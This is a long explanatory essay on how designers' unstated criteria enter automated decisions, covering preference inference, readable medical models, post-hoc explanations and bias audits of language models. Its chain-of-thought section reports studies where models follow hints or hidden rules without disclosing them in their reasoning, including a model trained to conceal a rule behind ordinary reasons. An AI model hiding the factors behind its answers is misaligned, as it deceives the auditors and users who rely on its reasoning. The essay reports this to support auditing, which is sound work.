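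This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. The true explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate very complex behaviour. If Clara's brain contains something like preferences and a flawed planner, the shortest program for π might work by computing them. The degenerate explanations, which have π inside them, would then be slightly longer than the true one. The arguments for the conjecture would also count against physics, which aims to explain events by laws and initial conditions. Someone could always propose a "law" that lists every event, but most physicists don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless.

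Armstrong's best reply is that simplicity still can't distinguish an explanation from its reverse, whether or not the conjecture is true. He accepts that very little extra information would rule out the three degenerate explanations, but expects others nearly as bad to take their place. The mathematics therefore shows that designers have to add something, but not how much.

Looking at how someone thinks might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does hold them. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell which motive she had, but only if they already knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

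### Which assumptions, and whose?

Designers have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a judgement about what people want, or how rational they are, that can't be learned from observation alone. One example is the assumption that people who regret a click the next day didn't really want the post.

The theorem doesn't prevent the company from publishing that assumption. It could announce that it hides a type of post if more than half of the users it surveys regret having clicked on one. Users could then object to the threshold or the survey question. Designers of such a system can't avoid normative assumptions, but they can state the ones they notice. Armstrong's warning about debugging matters because a programmer who thinks of a change as a bug fix has no reason to write it down as a judgement about users.

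The theorem also doesn't apply to classifiers whose target doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a suspect's DNA was on a gun. Designers of those systems can still bring in criteria through patches and proxy labels, but they could in principle check the results against the facts. A site can also predict clicks without normative assumptions, but it needs them when it tries to show people what they want instead of what they will click on.

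The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. He pointed out that when Garry Kasparov beat the chess computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997, it would have been ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and had failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had tried to lose to his own young daughter without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know that one game was a public match for a large prize and the other was meant to encourage a child, and what people usually want in those circumstances.

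Another objection is that human values may be fairly simple and people may be fairly good at acting on them, which would rule out the idea that Clara hates everything she does. Armstrong answers that a demand for simple values favours the conclusion that people have none, since a reward of zero for everything is as simple as possible. He adds that people's mistakes are often systematic, so a method that assumes people are competent apart from random slips will misread them. If someone wants to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every morning, the method will infer that they want to smoke. A defender can reply that a partly wrong account of people's values is still much better than a meaningless one. Both sides then accept that designers must assume something about rationality, but they disagree about how accurate the assumption has to be.

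Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree, sometimes even with those of the person being judged. The theorem applies to people too, so to agree they must be using similar normative assumptions, which Armstrong attributes to their shared evolution. He therefore thinks it is largely legitimate for programmers to rely on their own assumptions, and that for now there may be no other practical way.

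But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, and another in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Programmers and users would probably agree about a headline that promises a cure for cancer and leads to an advertisement. They are more likely to disagree about quizzes or celebrity gossip, and the filter's treatment of those posts depends most on who labelled the examples.

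The company could hand these decisions to outside raters, but it would still have to decide how to use their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers can give to raters, and Coyne says developers rarely make the choice explicit. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide on behalf of the wider population. Suppose most raters say that quizzes are fine, but the programmers think quizzes are clickbait. If the raters' role is to extend the programmers' judgement, the raters have made a mistake and need better instructions. If they are providing evidence, the programmers should give their answers some weight. If they have authority, the site should show the quizzes.

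### When an assumption is slightly wrong

Even an assumption that the designers have stated openly may be inaccurate. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people usually choose the better action but sometimes make random errors:

Pr(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. If eating cake is worth 1 more to Clara than declining it and β is 2, she eats it 88% of the time. With two options and β set to 1, the formula has the same form as the one developers use to fit a reward model to raters' picks. Training a chatbot that way therefore includes a normative assumption about how raters make mistakes.

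Even if this assumption is exactly right, a person's choices leave a lot undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the number of values an observer can learn from someone's choices with the number needed to describe the person's patience, rewards and beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, its formulas give 10 known values and 211 unknown ones. Economists and machine-learning researchers make different assumptions to settle the rest because they have different goals.

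In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person's real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the observer infers the wrong preferences. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any departure can lead to the wrong preferences. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can still identify the best actions when the person's errors follow some other pattern, provided the person takes those actions more often than the others. A wrong value of β does no harm either. But no standard model guarantees the right answer if the observer has the wrong *discount rate*, γ, which is how much the person values a reward in the next period compared with the same reward now. Designers typically choose this number somewhat arbitrarily.

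*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that the resulting error would also be small. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in γ, the distance is about 0.5 in some cases, and at that distance the inferred preferences are almost unrelated to the real ones.

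A simplified example shows how a small error can matter. Suppose a slice of cake gives Clara 100 units of pleasure today and 112 units of discomfort tomorrow, and she values tomorrow at 0.89 of today. For her, eating it is worth

100 − 0.89 × 112 = +0.32,

so she eats it. An observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.90 concludes that the cake is worth eating at that rate. But with her real rewards, the value at 0.90 is

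100 − 0.90 × 112 = −0.80.

A robot that planned with the observer's figure would serve the cake. But if it knew her real rewards, its own standard of patience would require it to refuse. The error reverses the decision because the pleasure and the discomfort almost cancel out.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that inferences about real people usually go this wrong. Designers may be able to exclude them by considering only certain kinds of reward function. They would then have to assume that the person's real reward function is one of those, which is another normative assumption.

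Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the learner eventually does almost as well as possible on average, the learner's behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation but generally nothing about how they rank the rest. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, they can estimate the whole reward function and bound the error. The paper notes that real people don't meet this assumption, because they would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

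Designers can also include human-like failings in the model and estimate them from the data. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) for language models playing three games in which individual and group interests conflict. Their equations allow for impatience, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random choices. Preferences inferred from standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the language models played, but a version of the researchers' model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success.

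Predicting behavior successfully can show that one set of assumptions predicts better than another, but not that it separates preferences from failings correctly, because reversing both the preferences and the failings would give the same predictions. Armstrong argues in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that we attribute preferences to people so that we can satisfy those preferences, which is a different aim from predicting behavior. Even the idea that a person has a reward function is open to dispute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people hold values they can't measure on a common scale, and that they construct some of their preferences instead of already having them.

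### Borrowing assumptions from human text

Armstrong has since suggested that large language models could supply the missing assumptions, because their training text is full of people describing what others did and why. He gave GPT-3, an early model, a description of Kasparov playing Deep Blue for a large prize and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. The answer was yes. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the answer was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her to enjoy the game.

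The theorem still applies, because a developer who relies on these answers assumes that people mostly describe each other's motives correctly. Armstrong adds that the model works only with descriptions. It might write sensibly about human flourishing but fail to apply the term to real people as we would, and it might extend the concept badly to situations unlike any in its training text.

The assumptions that models pick up from people can also be inaccurate. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions match how people expect others to behave. Newer models may differ, but copying human judgement more closely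 wouldn't necessarily remove an error that people make too.

In a clickbait filter, a model that overestimates people's rationality will tend to treat a click as evidence that the user wanted the post, so it may label too little as clickbait. The company might instruct the model only to "find posts that users wouldn't ultimately want to see", and nobody there would have written down, or even chosen, the assumption about rationality that determines which posts it finds.

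## Does opening up a system reveal its unstated criteria?

Designers who can't keep their own judgement out of a system can still let other people examine it. A bank could publish its source code, use a model simple enough to read, or explain each refusal to the applicant. If it uses a language model, it could show the reasoning the model writes before it answers. People call all of these transparency, but an applicant like Ben, who was refused a loan because his landline box was empty, would learn much more from some than from others.

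### Reading the code

The rule used to refuse Ben is easy to find because it is a line of code that checks for empty boxes. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why reading code without running it can reveal such a rule. Programmers usually make a program treat some cases differently by writing a conditional statement: if X, do Y, otherwise do Z. A reader can look for these statements, sort the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike, and run the program on one example from each group.

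New York's DNA software had a conditional statement of this kind, which a defence expert found by reading the code. At St George's, investigators proved discrimination from the penalties written into the program. In both cases a programmer had written the rule explicitly, and the people who read it already had reasons to be suspicious. Even then, reading the DNA software's code showed only that it could discard a locus. Researchers had to run the software to learn how often that changed a result.

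People who read a program's code can also miss problems in it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It passed the project's review and went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools for catching that kind of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they could detect. Kroll and colleagues also mention the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent to other programmers but do something malicious, such as miscounting votes. A decision criterion in a long program could be just as easy to overlook, although neither example involves one.

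A program's code doesn't fully determine its behaviour. The same line can do different things depending on which version of a library it runs with. Many programs also seed their random number generator with the time of day, so they draw a different sample on each run. If a tax office published such a program for choosing which returns to audit, an official could rerun it until it picked a particular person, and the published code wouldn't show it. And if a model updates itself after every decision, any published version is immediately out of date.

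Source code reveals least about a learned model because the designers don't write the function that makes the decision, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) note in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. The bank that trained a model on its loan officers' marks could publish all its code, and that code would be the same if the officers had never marked anyone down for being born abroad. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes instead of the code.

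Kroll and colleagues would rather have designers build systems that others can check. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, but programmers can write a particular program so that they can prove, for example, that race never affects its output. Such proofs help only with criteria that someone has thought of. Ben would learn nothing about empty boxes from a valid proof that the bank's program ignores race.

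### The model that counted asthma as a good sign

Some learned models are simple enough to read. The best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when a large American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk.

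*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real pattern in hospital records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk of death. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The hospitals needed to predict who would die if sent home, but the records showed who died after treatment. Relying on a model that had learned this pattern could have denied asthmatic patients the care they needed.

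The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct them for asthma, including removing that feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, so a network would recommend sending them home. The researchers chose a less accurate but readable model instead.

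Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from that project to train a *generalized additive model* with a few interactions between features. It adds up a separate score for each feature, plus scores for selected pairs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ sets the baseline, fⱼ is the score for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint score for a pair. The model has 46 features and 10 pairs, and each can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can look through all 56. It was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with.

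The asthma graph has only two positions, "no" and "yes", and "yes" is below zero. Suppose "yes" is at −0.3 (an invented figure). Consider a patient whose risk without asthma would be 10%, close to the average in the records, or log odds of about −2.2. Asthma lowers the log odds to −2.5, a risk of 7.6%. If the hospital admits only patients above 9%, it sends this patient home because of asthma. An expert can flatten the graph, which returns the risk to 10%, or move "yes" to +0.3, which raises the risk to 13%. The model adds the scores from the graphs, so neither edit changes the other graphs.

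Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too. The original project hadn't recognised either one. This is the strongest evidence here for readable models, because the readers found criteria they didn't already know about.

### Why an edit needs a record

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit such graphs with a mouse. The team used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero and called this conservative, because one could argue that the risk should be higher than average. The model also predicted that patients over 100 had about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised the older group's risk to that of slightly younger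 patients. In a sample of 5,000, this change affected 28 people, disproportionately women, and made the model wrong about two more of them.

The hospital can patch the model with these edits and still describe it as one that learns risk from patient records. Someone who later sees a flat asthma graph can't tell whether the records showed no effect or an editor removed one. Retraining the model on the same records will bring the old pattern back. GAM Changer therefore saves every edit with the time, an identifier and a note where the editor can give a reason.

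The reason for an edit matters because sensible editors disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. The model scored applicants with almost no debt worse than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another left the pattern in place, and another wanted to consult finance experts before changing it. An applicant's score could therefore depend on the editor's views about debt, and without a note explaining the edit, nobody could tell whether the score reflected those views or a pattern in the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't stop someone from adding a harmful bias, and that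 researchers still need to work out how to audit edits.

Whether a pattern needs editing also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out in talk slides that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under the care they normally get, so a low score for asthma is accurate. The same score is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

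### What does a readable weight stand for?

Even a reader who can see every score may not know what a feature means. In the pneumonia model, a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, lowers the predicted risk. Staff entered zero when they hadn't done the test or assumed the result was normal. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. The model is therefore partly using a doctor's impression of the patient, recorded as a blood test result. If the hospital began testing everyone, the zeros would disappear and the model would lose that information.

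The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. Staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered zero. The odd shape of the graph led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, but they couldn't have learned from the graph alone how staff filled in the records.

Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. That can help a doctor understand those predictions, but it would be a poor way to find a rare criterion that affects another patient.

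### Explanations computed after the decision

When a model is too complicated to read, its developers can run a second program to explain individual decisions. A *feature attribution* divides the score among the features. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, accept that both methods can help developers debug their own model, but argue that they fail when the explainer has a stake in what the explanation says. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, has such a stake because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

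The bank can explain a rejection truthfully without revealing that its model counts where applicants live. The model trained on the loan officers' marks gave each applicant their income in thousands minus 5, took off another 10 for living in the South, and approved anyone with at least 50. Suppose Dina earns $60,000 and lives in the South, so her mark is 45. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she earned $65,000, or that she would have got it if she lived in the North. The first explanation gives her no reason to suspect that her district counted.

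Attributions allow similar choices. For a simple additive model like this one, a widely used method called SHAP calculates the contribution of feature j as

wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is Dina's value, and x̄ⱼ is the average value in a comparison group. The bank chooses the group.

| Comparison group | Contribution of income | Contribution of district |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average income $50,000, half in the South) | +10 | −5 |
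| Borrowers in the South (average income $70,000) | −10 | 0 |

In the first row, only Dina's district counts against her, and in the second, only her income does. The bank can report either result without making an error.

Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom to choose among explanations in tests on standard datasets. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. One method gave age a large role, while another ranked capital gains highest. On a German credit dataset, a single method could produce more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Two models that agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions could also produce different explanations for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A bank could therefore pick whichever of two equally accurate models gave more convenient explanations.

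They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can check an explanation against it. There may be no correct way to divide the responsibility between Dina's income and her district, but whether her district affects the decision is still a matter of fact, and an examiner can test it by changing the district and checking whether the decision changes.

That is also why Bordt and colleagues think disclosure makes the explanations redundant. An examiner who can submit cases and see the decisions could check the bank's explanations against those decisions, but might as well test for discrimination directly. With the source code and training data as well, the examiner could rule out crude manipulation by confirming that the bank used a standard explanation method with sensible settings, but still couldn't show that one reasonable comparison group or model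 was the correct choice. Full disclosure allows more powerful tests, such as retraining the model with different settings, though these take a lot of staff and money. At either level of access, Bordt and colleagues advise the examiner to ignore the bank's explanations and investigate the system.

An honest explanation is still useful to Dina, since a raise to $65,000 really would change the answer. It can confirm that income is an effective criterion, but not that it is the only one.

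### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text included every factor that affected the answer, auditors could find unstated criteria by reading it. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

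*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A 2025 evaluation that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was the user's own opinion.

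These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases produced overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far larger than 12.9 points. Which text people see also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a final answer may leave it out because it is shorter.

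Hints are less visible in a model's reasoning when they are implied rather than stated. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examines 15 models that received signs of which answer someone would prefer. Among answers that followed the preference, it measures how often the reasoning stated a decision to do so. In every model the rate was lower when the preference was only implied, and lower when it came from a tool's output instead of the user's message. This is a practical problem for anyone monitoring an AI agent that reads web pages and files, because the agent gets much of its information through tools.

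Reasoning before answering can make a model less likely to follow a hint, but when the model still follows it, the reasoning may not mention it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), researchers added "I think the answer is X" to questions that the model Tulu could answer correctly. In one version of Tulu, reasoning before answering cut the rate of giving in to the suggestion from 90% to 1% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. The researchers then did a keyword search for mentions of the suggestion in 109 chains of thought where Tulu or another model, OLMo 2, had given in on a knowledge question. The search flagged two, and neither actually referred to the suggestion. The search could have missed paraphrases, and Tulu and OLMo 2 aren't specialised reasoning models, which tend to mention hints more often.

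The written steps may also have little to do with the answer. In 100 examples in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses without a hint contained at least one step that affected the answer, compared with only 15% of responses with a hint. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, the two chains of thought were 96% as similar as those from pairs with matching answers. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer.

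All of these experiments put the extra factor in the model's input, where the reasoning could easily refer to it. A criterion the model learned in training, such as a preference for long answers, doesn't appear in the input, so the reasoning may be even less likely to mention it. Developers could also train a model to conceal a criterion. In November 2026, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that they had trained a model to follow a hidden rule while giving ordinary reasons for its decisions. When a chain of thought names a suspicious factor, an auditor can investigate it, but to find the factors it omits, the auditor has to change the inputs and see which changes affect the answer.

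## How can tests from outside detect an unstated criterion?

In a *black-box test*, the tester can't see inside the system but can submit inputs and compare the decisions. The basic tool is the *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in only one factor, such as Ben's loan form with and without a number in the landline box. A single pair is enough in Ben's case because the bank's program always gives the same answer to the same form. Joe Collier's test at St George's was similar, though he changed two factors at once.

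Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary between runs, so one changed decision could be due to chance. Testers also usually want to know whether a factor tends to help or hurt applicants, which one pair can't show. For both reasons, they need many pairs and a statistical test.

### How many changed decisions are enough?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve loans, and a tester suspects that the model favours people who mention owning a dog. The tester takes 2,500 applications and writes two versions of each, with and without a sentence about a dog. In 2,410 pairs both versions get the same decision, so those pairs don't show whether the dog helps or hurts. In 60 pairs the model approves only the version with the dog, and in 30 it approves only the version without it. The versions with a dog therefore get 30 more approvals out of 2,500, an approval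 rate 1.2 percentage points higher.

If the dog made no difference, each of these 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and the tester would expect about 45 in each direction. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even. If b pairs flip one way and c flip the other,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value of 10 or more would occur by chance alone with a probability (p) of about 0.0016. Testers often treat any p below 0.05 as significant, so this is fairly strong evidence.

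The dog's p-value of 0.0016 is weaker evidence if the dog was one of fifty factors the tester tried. With fifty irrelevant factors and a threshold of 0.05, the tester should expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this chance by dividing the threshold by the number of factors, which gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. The dog's p-value is above this new threshold. A tester who still suspects the dog can collect a fresh set of pairs and test that factor alone.

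*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied a slightly more conservative version of McNemar's test to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model screened 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0036.

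McNemar's test can also miss changed decisions when they favour each group about equally often. For GPT-oss-120b, changing the name changed the decision in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. The test found no racial preference because 1,382 of these flips favoured the White name and 1,421 favoured the Black one. Some candidates would still have lost an interview when their name changed. Particular names may have affected the model's decisions for reasons unrelated to race, or its decisions may change after almost any edit.

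### When an edit changes more than one thing

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) investigated how much models react to edits in general. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing a sentence in each original question instead changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

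Editing a text to change one factor always changes other wording. Yang and colleagues therefore propose making a third version of each input, a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the real edit. A factor counts only if changing it has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they applied this standard to an earlier dataset on medical treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. But under the same standard, a clear gender bias remained in a task where models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

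McNemar's test already gives some protection, because a model that reacts to any rewording should change its decision about equally often in both directions. But the test doesn't help when an edit's side effect always pushes decisions the same way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) built male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording often associated with men or women, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Five older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

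To find out how much of this came from the wording, Keita and colleagues varied wording and identity cues (name, title and pronouns) separately on 300 résumés and four models. Male-style wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while male identity cues raised it in only four. Where the identity cues had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. A tester who had only résumés that changed both kinds of cue together could have attributed the whole gap to gender.

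The direction of a gap can also depend on which decision the tester measures. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more on average for the male versions of the résumés. Gao and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o-mini advanced women to a phone screen more often than men, by 1.9 points. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different résumés and only the first added gendered wording. But an employer couldn't tell from either result alone whether the model favours men or women.

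Even the format of the question can produce a false finding. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open-weight models compare résumés two at a time. When the models had to pick a winner, minority candidates appeared to win at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity vanished. Under the forced choice, they had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Position can matter outside audits too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and said it did so because the show was a big hit. It picked the show in all 30 trials when it was at the top of the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was at the end.

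Chen and Xiao also found that deleting obvious clues doesn't hide a candidate's background. Their résumés all listed English as the only language and differed only in a short passage about activities and interests. The models identified the intended background from that passage 76% of the time on average. But when the models scored each résumé separately for suitability, the difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. There was almost no sign in the scores that the models used a candidate's background, so an auditor who tested only whether they could infer it would have raised a false alarm.

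### Letting language models propose the factors

All these testers chose their factors in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that step as well. They looked for factors that changed a model's decision but that the model rarely gave as a reason. They studied seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then answered yes or no.

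The procedure first sorts the applications for a task into ten groups by content and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might sway a biased person, such as the tone of a loan application. For each factor, it describes one edit that would strengthen it and another that would weaken it. The language model isn't given the tested model's decisions, so it can't base its suggestions on chance patterns in them.

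A second language model then edits the applications into pairs, and a third judges whether anything else important has changed. This check removed 235 of 556 factors, or 42%. It removed résumé length because the editing model added responsibilities and achievements to make a résumé longer and deleted them to make it shorter, so a preference for the longer version could be a reasonable preference for a better candidate. It also removed school prestige, because the edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, and age, because the edits changed how much experience a candidate had. Any of the removed factors might still affect the models, but the pipeline didn't test them.

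Next, the pipeline collects ordinary answers from the model under test and drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of them. It repeats this check later on the pairs whose decisions flip. Mentioning a factor without using it as a reason isn't supposed to count as citing it, but the language model that does the checking sometimes confuses the two.

The pipeline tests the surviving factors in stages, starting with 200 applications and roughly doubling the number each time. After each stage, it runs McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Repeated checks make it more likely that a result will be significant by chance, so the early thresholds are much stricter. If the final threshold is 0.001, a factor tested on half of the applications needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass early. The pipeline also abandons a factor once it has less than a 1% chance of reaching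 significance. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study, or $97 for each bias found.

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 of these biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Some overlap, because changing a first name and changing pronouns count as separate tests of gender. Every gender result favoured women, and every result about race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The pipeline also found factors that a conventional discrimination audit might leave out. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in formal language, and QwQ-32B chose candidates more often when they said they spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

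In the loan task, the researchers varied a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with different decisions, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. In another pair, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, citing "potential fraud or misrepresentation", but approved it when the application described him as African American, calling the same figure a "strong income level".

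About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though they passed a stricter significance test. The intervals were calculated with a formula for two unrelated groups, which makes them wider than paired data require. Still, the exact size of any single effect is uncertain.

A test can also detect a shift without showing which criterion caused it. To check whether other languages had the same effect as Spanish, the researchers replaced it with French, German or Mandarin. In a first round of 200 pairs per language, Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points in the four models tested. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that Spanish partly stood in for ethnicity, but none of these results remained significant after the full correction.

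To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow secret rules without mentioning them in its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 rules. However, these rules used factors that the pipeline had already proposed in its main run, so this success rate is little evidence of whether it can find factors it would never propose.

A factor that a model cites in its reasoning can also be missing from the published rules. In the hiring task, candidates with an address in the job's city did 20 points better than the same candidates with an address in a distant country. The pipeline discarded this result because the reasoning openly discussed location, but location is still an unstated criterion if the employer's published criteria don't mention it. Conversely, a published criterion can affect decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning. An auditor looking for unstated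 criteria should therefore keep the factors that the model cites and compare every significant result with the published description.

The choice of standard makes a large difference for Grok, whose responses mentioned applicants' likely race or ethnicity much more readily than the other models' did. Of the 30 factors that the pipeline reported for at least one other model, the pipeline excluded 27 for Grok, 17 because the effect wasn't significant and 10 because Grok's responses had mentioned the factor. A model can therefore have a short list of uncited factors because its responses mention more of its criteria, even if it uses just as many.

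### Gaps that appeared only in realistic prompts

A well-made pair of inputs measures a factor's effect only under the conditions of the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), language models decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about two percentage points.

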